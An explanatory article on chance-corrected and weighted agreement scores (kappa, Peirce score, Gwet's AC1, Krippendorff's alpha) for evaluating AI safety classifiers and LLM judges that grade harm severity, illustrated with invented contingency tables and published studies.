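# Chance-corrected skill scores for AI safety classifiers that grade severity

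## Severity levels, contingency tables and the problem of rare harm

A safety classifier is a model that labels content, or the behaviour of an AI system, by how harmful it is. Companies place these classifiers between a chatbot and its users to block dangerous answers, and researchers run them over large batches of model output to measure how often a model misbehaves. Some are small models trained for the job, while others are general-purpose language models that judge content against a rubric in the prompt. Many return only "safe" or "unsafe", but some assign ordered levels of harm, such as safe, minor, serious and severe. Grading makes evaluation harder because a classifier can be wrong by one level or by three, and because most of the material it labels is harmless.

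Weather forecasters have faced much the same problem since the nineteenth century, because the weather that matters most is usually rare. They and the statisticians who study agreement between raters have devised kappa, weighted kappa, and the Heidke, Peirce and Gerrity scores to address it. Each score is a single number that adjusts for guessing in a different way, and an evaluator can compute all of them from one small table of counts.

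### Scales of harm

One reason to grade severity is that a yes/no label groups together responses that differ widely in harm. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks how to build a bomb. The answer might be a refusal, a warning about the law, a vague outline of the process, a step-by-step guide, or a guide with links to suppliers and some encouragement. They built a test set of 988 responses spread over four levels of harm and ran several existing classifiers on it. WildGuard, an openly released model that labels responses only as safe or unsafe, flagged 65.2% of them overall, but 6.5% at the mildest level, 50.0% at the second, 86.0% at the third and 83.4% at the most severe.

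Yin and colleagues also checked whether a classifier's confidence indicates severity, and found that it does so poorly. For two of the three classifiers they examined, the average probability of the word "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level of harm. Among 279 queries for which the test set held several responses, the order of the probabilities did not match the order of severity in 56 to 80, depending on the classifier. A classifier can be quite certain that a response is insulting even when the insult is mild. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters for its Gemini models give each response one score for the probability of harm and another for its magnitude, and a response can be low on one and high on the other.

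*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels and grades the unsafe ones at three levels, according to who suffers and who has to deal with the damage. Minor harm means slight discomfort or a small social effect, with no law broken, and the people affected can handle it themselves. Moderate harm can extend to the death of individuals and requires a government or professional agency to step in. Severe harm affects groups, with large-scale casualties or economic loss, and recovery takes national or international resources. Some kinds of harm don't have all three levels. For example, the dataset's guidelines list no severe form of copyright infringement and no minor form of human trafficking.

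Commercial services tend to grade by the content itself. Azure AI Content Safety grades text from 0 to 7, separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to Microsoft's documentation, last updated in November 2025. Customers can instead request a trimmed scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges level 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. Other scales have three, four or five levels, and one for the behaviour of AI agents has seven.

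All of these scales are ordinal, so their levels have an order but no stated distances between them. Azure's numerals are labels, not measurements. A text at level 6 is worse than a text at level 3, but it isn't "twice as bad", and the trimmed scale gives the same level 3 text a 2. There is also no reason to think the steps are equal on the Peking University scale, where one step leads from slight discomfort to, at worst, somebody's death, and the next leads from there to mass casualties.

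An operator can do a lot with only the order of the severity levels. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Foundry guardrails use the levels safe, low, medium and high, and customers can set a threshold, so that "medium" flags everything at medium or above. But calculating an average severity requires assigning distances between the levels, as does any score that penalizes an error of three levels more than an error of one.

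### The level that means "nothing there"

Most severity scales have a lowest level, safe, that means no harm, followed by levels such as low, medium and high that grade how much harm is present. In *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, a paper on rater agreement, Warrens (2013) calls a scale dichotomous-ordinal if it has one level for the absence of something and further levels for how much of it is present, such as no disability, moderate disability and severe disability. A continuous-ordinal scale, such as low, moderate and high, has no level for absence.

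The distinction comes from psychiatry and clinical medicine. *Assessing Inter-Rater Reliability for Rating Scales* (Cicchetti, 1976) proposed weights for partial agreement that depend on whether the scale includes a point for absence. Bloor explains in *A computer program to determine interrater reliability for dichotomous-ordinal rating scales* that this gives two raters who differ only over the grade of a symptom more credit than two who differ over whether the patient has it at all. The argument applies fairly well to moderation. If a classifier rates a slightly harmful item as serious, the operator reacts too strongly, but if it rates the item as safe, the operator may not react at all. In Microsoft's Foundry filters, for example, content rated safe passes at any threshold.

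Not every scale fits this pattern, and the names of the levels are a poor guide to which ones do:

- Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses Safe, Controversial and Unsafe. The middle level looks like mild harm, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application is judging.
- OpenAI had a reasoning model grade unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), "negligible" covers harm that would be small at worst and also harm that is extremely unlikely to happen, so the scale mixes severity with likelihood and its lowest level is not a level of absence.
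- In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model grades reported incidents from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories of harm, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Absence and a trace of harm share one level.
- Scores on the moderation service Hive run from 0 to 3, but for spam, promotions, phone numbers and child exploitation only 0 and 3 exist. Hive's *Text Moderation* warns that a 3 there means only that the content is present. An analyst who pooled the categories would count a phone number among the most severe items on the platform.

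An evaluator has to read the definitions of the severity levels before choosing a score, because a penalty for confusing "safe" with "minor" makes sense only if "safe" means that the harm is absent.

### The contingency table

An evaluator judges a classifier by comparing its output with a reference label, which is the severity level the evaluator treats as correct. The reference label usually comes from people or from a fixed rule, and BingoGuard uses both. Experts labelled the responses in its test set. For the training data, Yin and colleagues tuned four text generators, one for each level of harm, and gave each response the level of the generator that produced it. People often disagree about severity, but for now the reference label counts as the truth.

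A contingency table, which machine-learning researchers usually call a confusion matrix, counts items by reference label and predicted label. Here the rows are reference labels and the columns are predicted labels, both in rising order of severity. Correct labels lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and all off-diagonal cells are errors. Cells below the diagonal count under-calls, where the classifier predicts a lower level than the reference label, and cells above it count over-calls. The base rate of a level, which weather forecasters call climatology, is the share of items with that reference label, or its row total divided by the total number of items.

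The following sections use one invented example, in which two classifiers, A and B, label the same 1,000 items. Of these items, 900 are safe, 60 minor, 30 serious and 10 severe, so the base rates are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Severe harm may be far rarer than 1% in real traffic, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.

Classifier A:

| Reference label | Predicted safe | Predicted minor | Predicted serious | Predicted severe | Total |
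|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 880 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 900 |
| Minor | 15 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| Serious | 3 | 7 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Severe | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 898 | 64 | 38 | 0 | 1,000 |

Classifier B:

| Reference label | Predicted safe | Predicted minor | Predicted serious | Predicted severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 820 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 900 |
| Minor | 6 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 60 |
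| Serious | 1 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 827 | 94 | 52 | 27 | 1,000 |

Both classifiers label 40 minor items and 20 serious items correctly, but they differ on safe and severe items. A labels more of the safe items correctly but never uses the "severe" label. It labels eight of the ten severe items serious and the other two minor. B labels eight of the ten severe and the other two serious, but it also raises more false alarms, including ten safe items that it labels severe. Of A's 60 errors, 35 rate the item too low and 25 rate it too high. Of B's 112 errors, 13 are too low and 99 are too high.

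Which classifier is better depends on how the operator uses the labels. Suppose an operator sends every item labelled "severe" to a member of staff. With A, staff see no items. With B, they see 27, of which 8 are severe. If the operator instead blocks everything labelled "serious" or above, A blocks 28 of the 40 items that deserve it, along with 10 that don't. B blocks 35 of the 40, along with 44 that don't. A reasonable operator could prefer A for blocking, but it is hard to see how anyone could prefer it for sending items to staff.

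### Why accuracy fails

The most obvious summary of such a table is accuracy, the share of items on the diagonal. A scores 0.940 and B scores 0.888. A classifier that labels every item "safe" scores 0.900.

A scores well above B on accuracy, and B scores below the constant classifier. Yet the constant classifier detects none of the 100 harmful items, while B labels 93 of them as harmful to some degree. Accuracy can mislead in the same way with two classes. Google's teaching material on machine learning gives the example of a model that classifies 100 tumours, 91 of them benign. The model is right about 91 tumours in total but detects only one of the nine malignant ones, and a model that always predicts "benign" would be right just as often.

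A little algebra shows where the trouble comes from. Write $n_{ij}$ for the number of items in row $i$ and column $j$, $n_{i+}$ for the total of row $i$, and $N$ for the number of items. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_{ii} = \sum_i \frac{n_{i+}}{N}\cdot\frac{n_{ii}}{n_{i+}}$$

The first fraction in the last sum is the base rate of level $i$. The second is the recall at that level, the share of its items that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is thus an average of the recalls, weighted by the base rates. For A, it is 0.90 × 0.978 + 0.06 × 0.667 + 0.03 × 0.667 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.940. The severe level can never contribute more than 0.01. If A recognised every severe item, its accuracy would rise to 0.950, the same gain as correcting ten of its twenty false alarms on safe items. A gets 60 more safe items right than B, and B gets 8 more severe items right than A, so A leads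 by 52 items in a thousand.

This problem also occurs with real data. Ji and colleagues trained a severity classifier on their dataset and report an accuracy of 0.85. Its recall is 0.85 for moderate harm, 0.64 for severe harm and 0.47 for minor harm. Those three recalls could average 0.85 only if nearly every item were moderate, so the accuracy figure must also include safe items, which the classifier handles better. The overall accuracy does not show that the classifier mislabels more than a third of the severe cases.

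Base rates also depend on how the test set was assembled. All 988 responses in the BingoGuard test set are harmful, each at one of four levels, so a classifier that always answered "unsafe" would reach a detection rate of 100% there, compared with 79.4% for the best real classifier. Yin and colleagues also test on other collections that contain safe items, where false alarms would lower the constant classifier's score. Still, always giving the same label, whether "safe" or any other, can inflate a score if the test set contains enough items at that level.

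### Three demands on a better score

A better score has to discount guessing. Forecasters define skill as accuracy beyond that of an unskilled reference. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group, lists random chance and climatology among the usual references, and notes that a forecast may be more accurate only because the weather was easier to forecast. Chance correction puts skill on a scale where a specified kind of guessing gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. The difficulty is choosing which kind of guessing to use, because there are many. One strict requirement, which Taggart and Loveday (2026) trace through the meteorological literature in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, is that all constant forecasts and all random forecasts should get the same expected score.

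Subtracting a reference score to correct for guessing doesn't by itself change the ranking of A and B, because it shifts both scores by the same amount. If the reference is a classifier that always answers "safe", A scores 0.040 above it and B scores 0.012 below it.

A score should also penalize errors more the further they are from the truth. Accuracy treats a severe item labelled "serious" exactly like a severe item labelled "safe", though the operator probably still blocks the first, while the second goes out to the user. The simplest fix is to count how many levels each label is off by. A's errors add up to 70 levels, B's to 157 and the constant classifier's to 150. Counting levels assumes that all steps are equal, which need not be true of an ordinal scale, but squaring the gaps or giving extra weight to the step between absence and presence would also be an assumption. The choice hardly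 matters for comparing A and B in this example. A makes 50 errors of one level, 10 of two levels and none of three, and B makes 77, 25 and 10. Because B makes more errors at every distance, A does better on any score that adds up a penalty for each item, as long as the penalty depends only on distance.

The remaining requirement is that the most common level should not decide the result. Of B's 112 errors, 80 fall on safe items, and if every item counts equally, those 80 will outweigh any result on the ten severe items. A score can put B ahead by giving rare levels more weight than their share of the items, or by penalising under-calling more than over-calling. Both methods make the score depend more on the ten severe items, where relabelling a single item changes recall by a tenth.

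## What counts as agreement by chance

Almost every chance-corrected score for a contingency table has the same form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, which for a classifier compared with reference labels is its accuracy. $P_e$ is the agreement expected from some form of guessing. The numerator, $P_o - P_e$, is the classifier's improvement over guessing, and the denominator, $1 - P_e$, is the largest improvement possible. A classifier that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

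An evaluator can count $P_o$ from the data but has to assume a model of guessing to calculate $P_e$. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on agreement between annotators, warns that the word "chance" obscures this, since expected agreement always depends on a particular model of how labels would be assigned. The choice of model can change $P_e$ greatly. For Classifier A, which has an accuracy of 0.940, expected agreement is 0.813 under one common model and 0.062 under another.

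### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists ran into the problem in 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had spent that spring forecasting "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table:

| Observed | Forecast no tornado | Forecast tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tornado | 2,680 | 72 | 2,752 |
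| Tornado | 23 | 28 | 51 |
| Total | 2,703 | 100 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after his paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time without studying the weather. Gilbert thought the fallacy was to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare.

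To correct for this, Gilbert worked out how many tornadoes Finley would have forecast correctly by luck. If 51 tornadoes occur in 2,803 cases, someone who forecasts 100 at random can expect 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted this number from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed, then divided to get 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216. This score does not count the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado as hits.

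The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different route that November. Suppose that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction $i$ of the forecasts, and that the rest come from somebody who ignores the weather and says "tornado" with probability $r$. The hit rate $H$ (the share of tornadoes that were forecast) and the false alarm rate $F$ (the share of quiet cases with a tornado forecast) are then

$$H = i + (1-i)\,r, \qquad F = (1-i)\,r$$

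Subtracting gives $i = H - F$, which is the Peirce score for two classes. For Finley, $i$ = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523 and $r$ = 0.055. Finley did as well as a forecaster who knew the answer about half the time and otherwise forecast a tornado at random about once in 18 cases.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated another figure in 1888 by applying Gilbert's correction to both kinds of correct forecast. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would be right 94.7% of the time, so Finley's score is (0.966 − 0.947) / (1 − 0.947) = 0.355. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) prints 0.365 for the same forecasts, but its formula also gives 0.355. Doolittle had no faith in the result because Finley's percentage mixed two different kinds of forecast, and wrote that removing chance from such mixtures "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Meteorologists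 later named the formula after Heidke, who published it in 1926, and psychologists named it after Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two raters.

### Guessers who copy the label totals

Cohen's kappa works for any number of levels. Write $p_i$ for the base rate of level $i$ and $s_i$ for the share of all items to which the classifier gives label $i$. Then

$$P_e = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

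The guesser here uses each label as often as the classifier does but assigns them without looking at the items. For A, the guesser's expected agreement with the reference labels is 0.90 × 0.898 + 0.06 × 0.064 + 0.03 × 0.038 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.813, and kappa is (0.940 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.679. B uses "safe" less often, so its guesser's expected agreement is lower, at 0.752, and B's kappa is 0.549. The Heidke skill score is the same quantity as kappa. METplus' *Appendix C Verification Measures*, part of the manual for a forecast-checking software package, lists "Cohen's K" as another name for the score.

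A constant classifier always gets a kappa of 0. If it labels everything "safe", its accuracy and expected agreement are both 0.90, because shuffling a thousand identical labels changes nothing. The baseline depends on the classifier, as Gilbert wanted, but this also means that A and B have different baselines.

Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the two sets of labels first. With $m_i = (p_i + s_i)/2$,

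$$P_e = \sum_i m_i^2$$

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* distinguishes kappa, which allows the two raters to use a label at different rates, from pi, which assumes that they share one rate. Pi's assumption is fair for two annotators from the same pool who have read the same guidelines, but odd for a classifier and a reference label, because a classifier that over-calls uses labels at different rates from the reference. The practical difference is small here. Under pi, A scores 0.679 and B scores 0.545. The classifier that always answers "safe" gets −0.038, slightly worse than guessing, because two guessers who each said "safe" 95% of the time would agree with each other a little more often than this classifier agrees with the reference labels.

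Krippendorff's alpha, in its unweighted form and with two complete sets of labels, is Scott's pi with a small-sample correction:

$$P_e = 1 - \frac{2N}{2N-1}\Bigl(1 - \sum_i m_i^2\Bigr)$$

With 1,000 items, the small-sample correction in Krippendorff's alpha changes Scott's pi only in the fourth decimal place. Researchers choose alpha mostly because it also works with more than two raters, missing labels, and distance weights like those of weighted kappa.

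### Guessers who ignore the totals

A simpler guesser picks among the $q$ levels with equal probability and is right $1/q$ of the time, whatever the base rates are. Psychologists know the resulting score as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S. METplus offers it as a variant of the Heidke score, with the expected share correct set to $1/q$ by default. That makes sense for seasonal forecasts, where forecasters often define "below normal", "normal" and "above normal" so that each occurs a third of the time. Severity levels are far from equally common. With four levels, A gets (0.940 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.920, B gets 0.851, and the classifier that always answers "safe" gets 0.867. A fixed baseline only rescales accuracy, so the score always ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy does.

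Kilem Gwet's AC1, from the early 2000s, is harder to judge. For $q$ levels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives its expected agreement as

$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_i m_i (1 - m_i)$$

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains Gwet's reasoning for two classes. Gwet supposes that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the others. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one rater flipped a coin, in which case the raters agree half the time. So $P_e$ is half the probability that at least one rater flipped. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it as $4m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the pooled share of positive labels. This assumes that every label may have been a coin flip when half of all labels are positive, and that hardly any were when nearly all labels are the same. Halving the approximation gives $P_e =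 2m(1-m)$.

Vach and Gerke point out that $2m(1-m)$ is also the probability that two independent raters, each with a rate of $m$, *disagree*. AC1 therefore subtracts an expected disagreement from an observed agreement, and it moves in the opposite direction from kappa. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of items. If both label half the items positive, kappa and AC1 are both 0.60. If both label 90% of the items positive, independent raters would agree 82% of the time, and 80% is the lowest agreement possible. Kappa then falls to −0.11, while AC1 rises to 0.76.

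In the running example, AC1 is 0.936 for A and 0.878 for B. The constant classifier's pooled shares are 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, so its expected agreement is 0.032 and its AC1 is (0.900 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.032) = 0.897. It therefore scores higher than B, although it detects none of the 100 harmful items and B flags 93 of them. Gilbert's complaint of 1884 also applies to AC1 as it stands, because Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.964 and a forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores 0.981.

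There are arguments for AC1. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes its baseline as more stable when classes are imbalanced, and *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations with several raters and two classes in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. AC1's model of guessing is also believable in the setting for which Gwet designed it. If two experienced doctors both call 95% of patients healthy, they probably aren't guessing at random. But an evaluator is trying to find out whether a safety classifier's grades depend on what is in the items, and AC1 assumes that they do whenever the labels are lopsided. Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that this compares both measures with a "true" value taken from Gwet's own model, which AC1 was almost bound to match better.

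Verbal labels make the problem worse. Landis and Koch proposed a widely used scale for kappa, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On this scale, A's kappa is substantial and B's is moderate. Researchers often apply the same labels to AC1, though Vach and Gerke object to this. The AC1 scores of A, B and the constant classifier would all be labeled almost perfect.

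### The Peirce score with four levels

Peirce's score extends to more than two levels, and there it departs slightly from the general form:

$$\text{Peirce score} = \frac{P_o - \sum_i p_i\, s_i}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

The numerator is the same as kappa's, the classifier's accuracy minus the expected accuracy of a random guesser with the same label totals. The denominator is that difference for a perfect classifier, which uses each label at its base rate $p_i$, so it equals $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. With two levels, the score reduces to $H - F$.

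The score is 0.127 / 0.185 = 0.684 for A and 0.136 / 0.185 = 0.735 for B, which reverses their order under kappa. Kappa ranks B lower only because it divides B's larger numerator by 0.248 and A's by 0.187. The 0.248 is the lead over chance that B would have if it labeled every item correctly while keeping its current label totals. That is impossible because B uses "severe" 27 times when only 10 items are severe, so its kappa can't reach 1 unless its totals change.

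Some algebra shows where B gains. The Peirce score is a weighted average of two-class Peirce scores, one for each level against all the others, with weights proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$:

| Level against the rest | Weight | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.485 | 0.798 | 0.841 |
| Minor | 0.304 | 0.641 | 0.609 |
| Serious | 0.157 | 0.648 | 0.634 |
| Severe | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.781 |

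The severe level has only about a twentieth of the total weight, five times its weight in accuracy, but A's complete failure there is enough to decide the comparison. B also separates safe from harmful items better. It does slightly worse on the two middle levels, where it raises more false alarms.

Here are all six measures together, with the constant classifier in the last column:

| Measure | What the guesser does | A | B | Always "safe" |
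|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa (Heidke) | Keeps the classifier's label totals | 0.679 | 0.549 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | Uses the pooled totals | 0.679 | 0.545 | −0.038 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As pi, corrected for sample size | 0.679 | 0.546 | −0.037 |
| Fixed baseline, 1/q | Picks every level equally often | 0.920 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Flips coins, rarely if labels are lopsided | 0.936 | 0.878 | 0.897 |
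| Peirce score | Keeps the classifier's label totals | 0.684 | 0.735 | 0 |

### Near-total agreement and a score of zero

AC1 owes much of its popularity to a feature of kappa that many researchers regard as a defect. When nearly all items belong to one level, two raters can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near 0. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990, and it is now called the prevalence paradox or kappa paradox. If both raters say "safe" 99% of the time, independent guessing already produces 98% agreement, and kappa is calculated by dividing any agreement beyond that by the remaining two percentage points.

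Most people who encounter the paradox today treat it as a flaw in kappa. *AdversaBench* (2026), a paper on automated attacks on language models, says that kappa falls sharply when labels are skewed, even if the judges substantively agree on hard cases. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had two language models decide whether safety or ethics was central to a research paper. They agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. Silva also reported an AC1 of 0.79, calling it robust to the imbalance in the results, where 77% of papers passed. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on the scores of 13 of 14 models for one attribute and all 14 for another. The paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both and prefers AC1. The second 0.00 can't be right, because when raters agree on everything, kappa is either 1 or, if they used only one label, zero divided by zero.

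*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested six language models as judges, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A and Gemma 3. The researchers collected 300 answers to requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 answers to requests about violence, crime and similar matters, then translated each answer into five other languages. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether it was a refusal and whether it was safe. A consistent judge should give the same verdict in all six languages, so the researchers treated the languages as six raters and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each judge.

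On the refusal question, for the advice requests, the results looked like this:

| Judge | Same verdict across languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.00% | undefined |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemma | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemini | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| Llama | 99.78% | 0.67 |
| Haiku | 99.37% | 0.16 |

The rates at which Command-A and Gemini agree with themselves differ by no more than 0.01 percentage points, but by alpha, one model is no more consistent than chance and the other is very reliable.

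A single stray verdict would account for the alpha of 0. With 300 answers in six languages, there are 1,800 verdicts and 4,500 pairs of verdicts on the same answer. If a judge labels one version of one answer a refusal and nothing else, that verdict differs from the other five on the same answer. Those 5 pairs are 0.11% of the 4,500, which leaves 99.89% agreement. Two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set would also differ 0.11% of the time, so observed and expected disagreement are equal and alpha is exactly 0. Adding one other answer that the judge labeled a refusal in all six languages would raise alpha to Gemini's 0.86, so the difference between the two scores may be due to one answer out of 300.

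Vishnubhotla and colleagues give both interpretations of such numbers in the same paper. When describing their method, they say that skewed labels can deflate alpha and kappa even when judges often agree, and that raw agreement helps separate real inconsistency from "metric artifacts". When discussing their results, they instead say that the high raw agreement is misleading, because it comes from judges repeating the dominant label and shows no meaningful reliability.

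The second interpretation is closer to what alpha is meant to measure. The data contain almost no refusals, so they can't show whether a judge would recognise one, and a program that printed "no" 1,800 times would have done at least as well as Command-A on this test. The first interpretation still has some merit. If the generator model almost never refused, then 1,799 verdicts of "no refusal" were presumably correct, and an operator would be foolish to discard Command-A as no better than random because of the one remaining verdict. A coefficient that depends this heavily on one answer is also a poor basis for ranking judges.

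In the other half of the experiment, which used violent and criminal requests, the generator mostly did refuse. There, Command-A's alpha for refusal is 0.91 and Gemma's is 0.96, although their raw agreement is *lower* than on the advice data, at 95.97% and 98.36%. These judges can therefore tell refusals from answers quite consistently when the data contains refusals. The 0.00 correctly described the advice data, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of the judge's ability. Replacing it with an AC1 near 1 would be the opposite mistake, because it would credit the judge with an ability that the advice data didn't test. It is better to test the judge again on data that includes refusals.

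Some low values reflect real disagreement rather than the paradox. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six judges with one another on whether the English advice was safe, raw agreement was 73.77% and alpha was −0.04. Haiku had rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, and the other judges mostly hadn't. An evaluator who attributed the low alpha to the skew would miss this disagreement.

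### Does chance matter when the truth is known?

All of this assumes that a classifier's score needs correcting for chance, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, deny in *Balanced Accuracy*. They argue that kappa and alpha measure whether two annotators label things consistently, while someone choosing a judge wants to know how often it is right. "Correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known," they write. The argument is plausible. Two annotators may agree by luck and both be wrong, so their agreement needs discounting before it counts as evidence of the truth. When there is a reference label to check against, a correct label is correct however the classifier arrived at it, and a correct block protects the user just as well if the classifier got it right by luck.

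Evaluators usually want to know how the classifier will perform on new items, and a constant classifier's 900 correct answers carry no information about that beyond the base rate. A score needs a fixed value that means the labels give no information about the items. Accuracy has no such value, since a constant classifier scored 0.900 in the running example and 0.982 in the tornado example.

Collot and colleagues in fact supply one. The measure on which they build their case is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and they note that its value for random guessing is 0. This is Peirce's score of 1884 under another name. They also give the zero a meaning that needs no imaginary guesser. Suppose that a share $x$ of a model's answers really are violations. A judge with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR will report a share

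$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$$

If the real violation rates of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the rates measured with the judge will differ by $J\,\Delta x$, where $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. A judge with $J = 0.5$ therefore halves every difference between models, and one with $J = 0$ gives the same rate to a model that never produces a violation and to one that always does.

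The valid part of the objection concerns kappa's particular baseline. Kappa treats the classifier and the reference label interchangeably, so it stays the same when the rows and columns of the table are swapped. When Stephenson swapped Finley's forecasts with his observations, the Peirce score fell from 0.523 to 0.272, while the Heidke score didn't change. This symmetry is desirable when comparing two annotators of equal standing, but there is no reason to want it when comparing a classifier with a reference label. It also makes kappa's scale depend on the classifier's own label totals.

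The difference can change which judge a company picks. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges label 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. The first judge catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the second catches 47 and raises 69. The second has higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, and higher kappa, which works out to 0.42 against 0.38. The first has a higher Youden's J, 0.61 to 0.49, and is the better choice for comparing violation rates between models. But about two thirds of its alarms are false, so a team that had to read every alarm might reasonably choose by kappa instead.

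## Penalties that grow with distance: weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa, like accuracy, takes no account of how far off an error is. Cohen proposed weighted kappa in 1968 to correct this. The evaluator sets a penalty $w_{ij}$ for each combination of reference level $i$ and predicted level $j$, with no penalty on the diagonal. The score then compares two averages:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, n_{ij}/N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_i\, s_j}$$

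The numerator is the observed disagreement, which is the classifier's average penalty per item. The denominator is the expected disagreement, which is the average penalty of the guesser used in ordinary kappa. That guesser uses each label as often as the classifier does, but without regard to the items. If every error has a penalty of 1, the formula reduces to ordinary kappa. A classifier that gives every item the same label scores 0 with any weights, because its guesser also gives every item that label.

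Linear weights charge one point per level, $|i-j|$. Quadratic weights charge $(i-j)^2$, so an error of three levels costs nine times as much as an error of one. Warrens calls the quadratic version the most popular. For the two classifiers in the running example, the sums come out like this:

| Weights | A: observed / expected | A: score | B: observed / expected | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.070 / 0.267 | 0.737 | 0.157 / 0.388 | 0.595 |
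| Quadratic | 0.090 / 0.444 | 0.797 | 0.267 / 0.731 | 0.635 |

Classifier A, which never detects severe harm, leads B by 0.130 on ordinary kappa, 0.142 with linear weights and 0.162 with quadratic weights. Penalties that grow with distance therefore widen its lead.

### The quadratic version as a correlation

Number the levels from 0 to 3, and let $X$ be an item's reference level and $Y$ its predicted level. The observed part of quadratic kappa is the mean squared gap between them, and the expected part depends only on the label totals, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) sets out. For a guesser, $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and the expected squared difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means. So

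$$\kappa_q = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared gap}}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2}$$

For A, the denominator is 0.2475 + 0.1964 + 0.0001 = 0.4440. For B, it is 0.2475 + 0.4672 + 0.0166 = 0.7313.

The mean squared gap equals the same denominator minus twice the covariance of $X$ and $Y$. Substituting this gives

$$\kappa_q = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + (\mu_X - \mu_Y)^2}$$

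Pearson's correlation $r$ divides the same covariance by $\sigma_X\sigma_Y$. Since $2\sigma_X\sigma_Y$ is never larger than $\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2$, a positive quadratic kappa can't exceed $r$, and it equals $r$ only if the two sets of labels have the same mean and the same spread. Quadratic kappa is thus a correlation with a deduction for labels that are too high, too low, too spread out or too close together.

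A has a correlation of 0.803 and a deduction for bias of only 0.006. B has a correlation of 0.683 and a deduction of 0.048, because its labels average 0.279 against a true average of 0.150 and also vary more. Most of the difference between A and B comes from their correlations.

### Why A wins without detecting severe harm

Multiplying each cell of the contingency tables by its penalty and adding up the rows shows where the points come from:

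| Reference label | A: linear | B: linear | A: quadratic | B: quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 25 | 120 | 35 | 220 |
| Minor | 20 | 24 | 20 | 32 |
| Serious | 13 | 11 | 19 | 13 |
| Severe | 12 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 157 | 90 | 267 |

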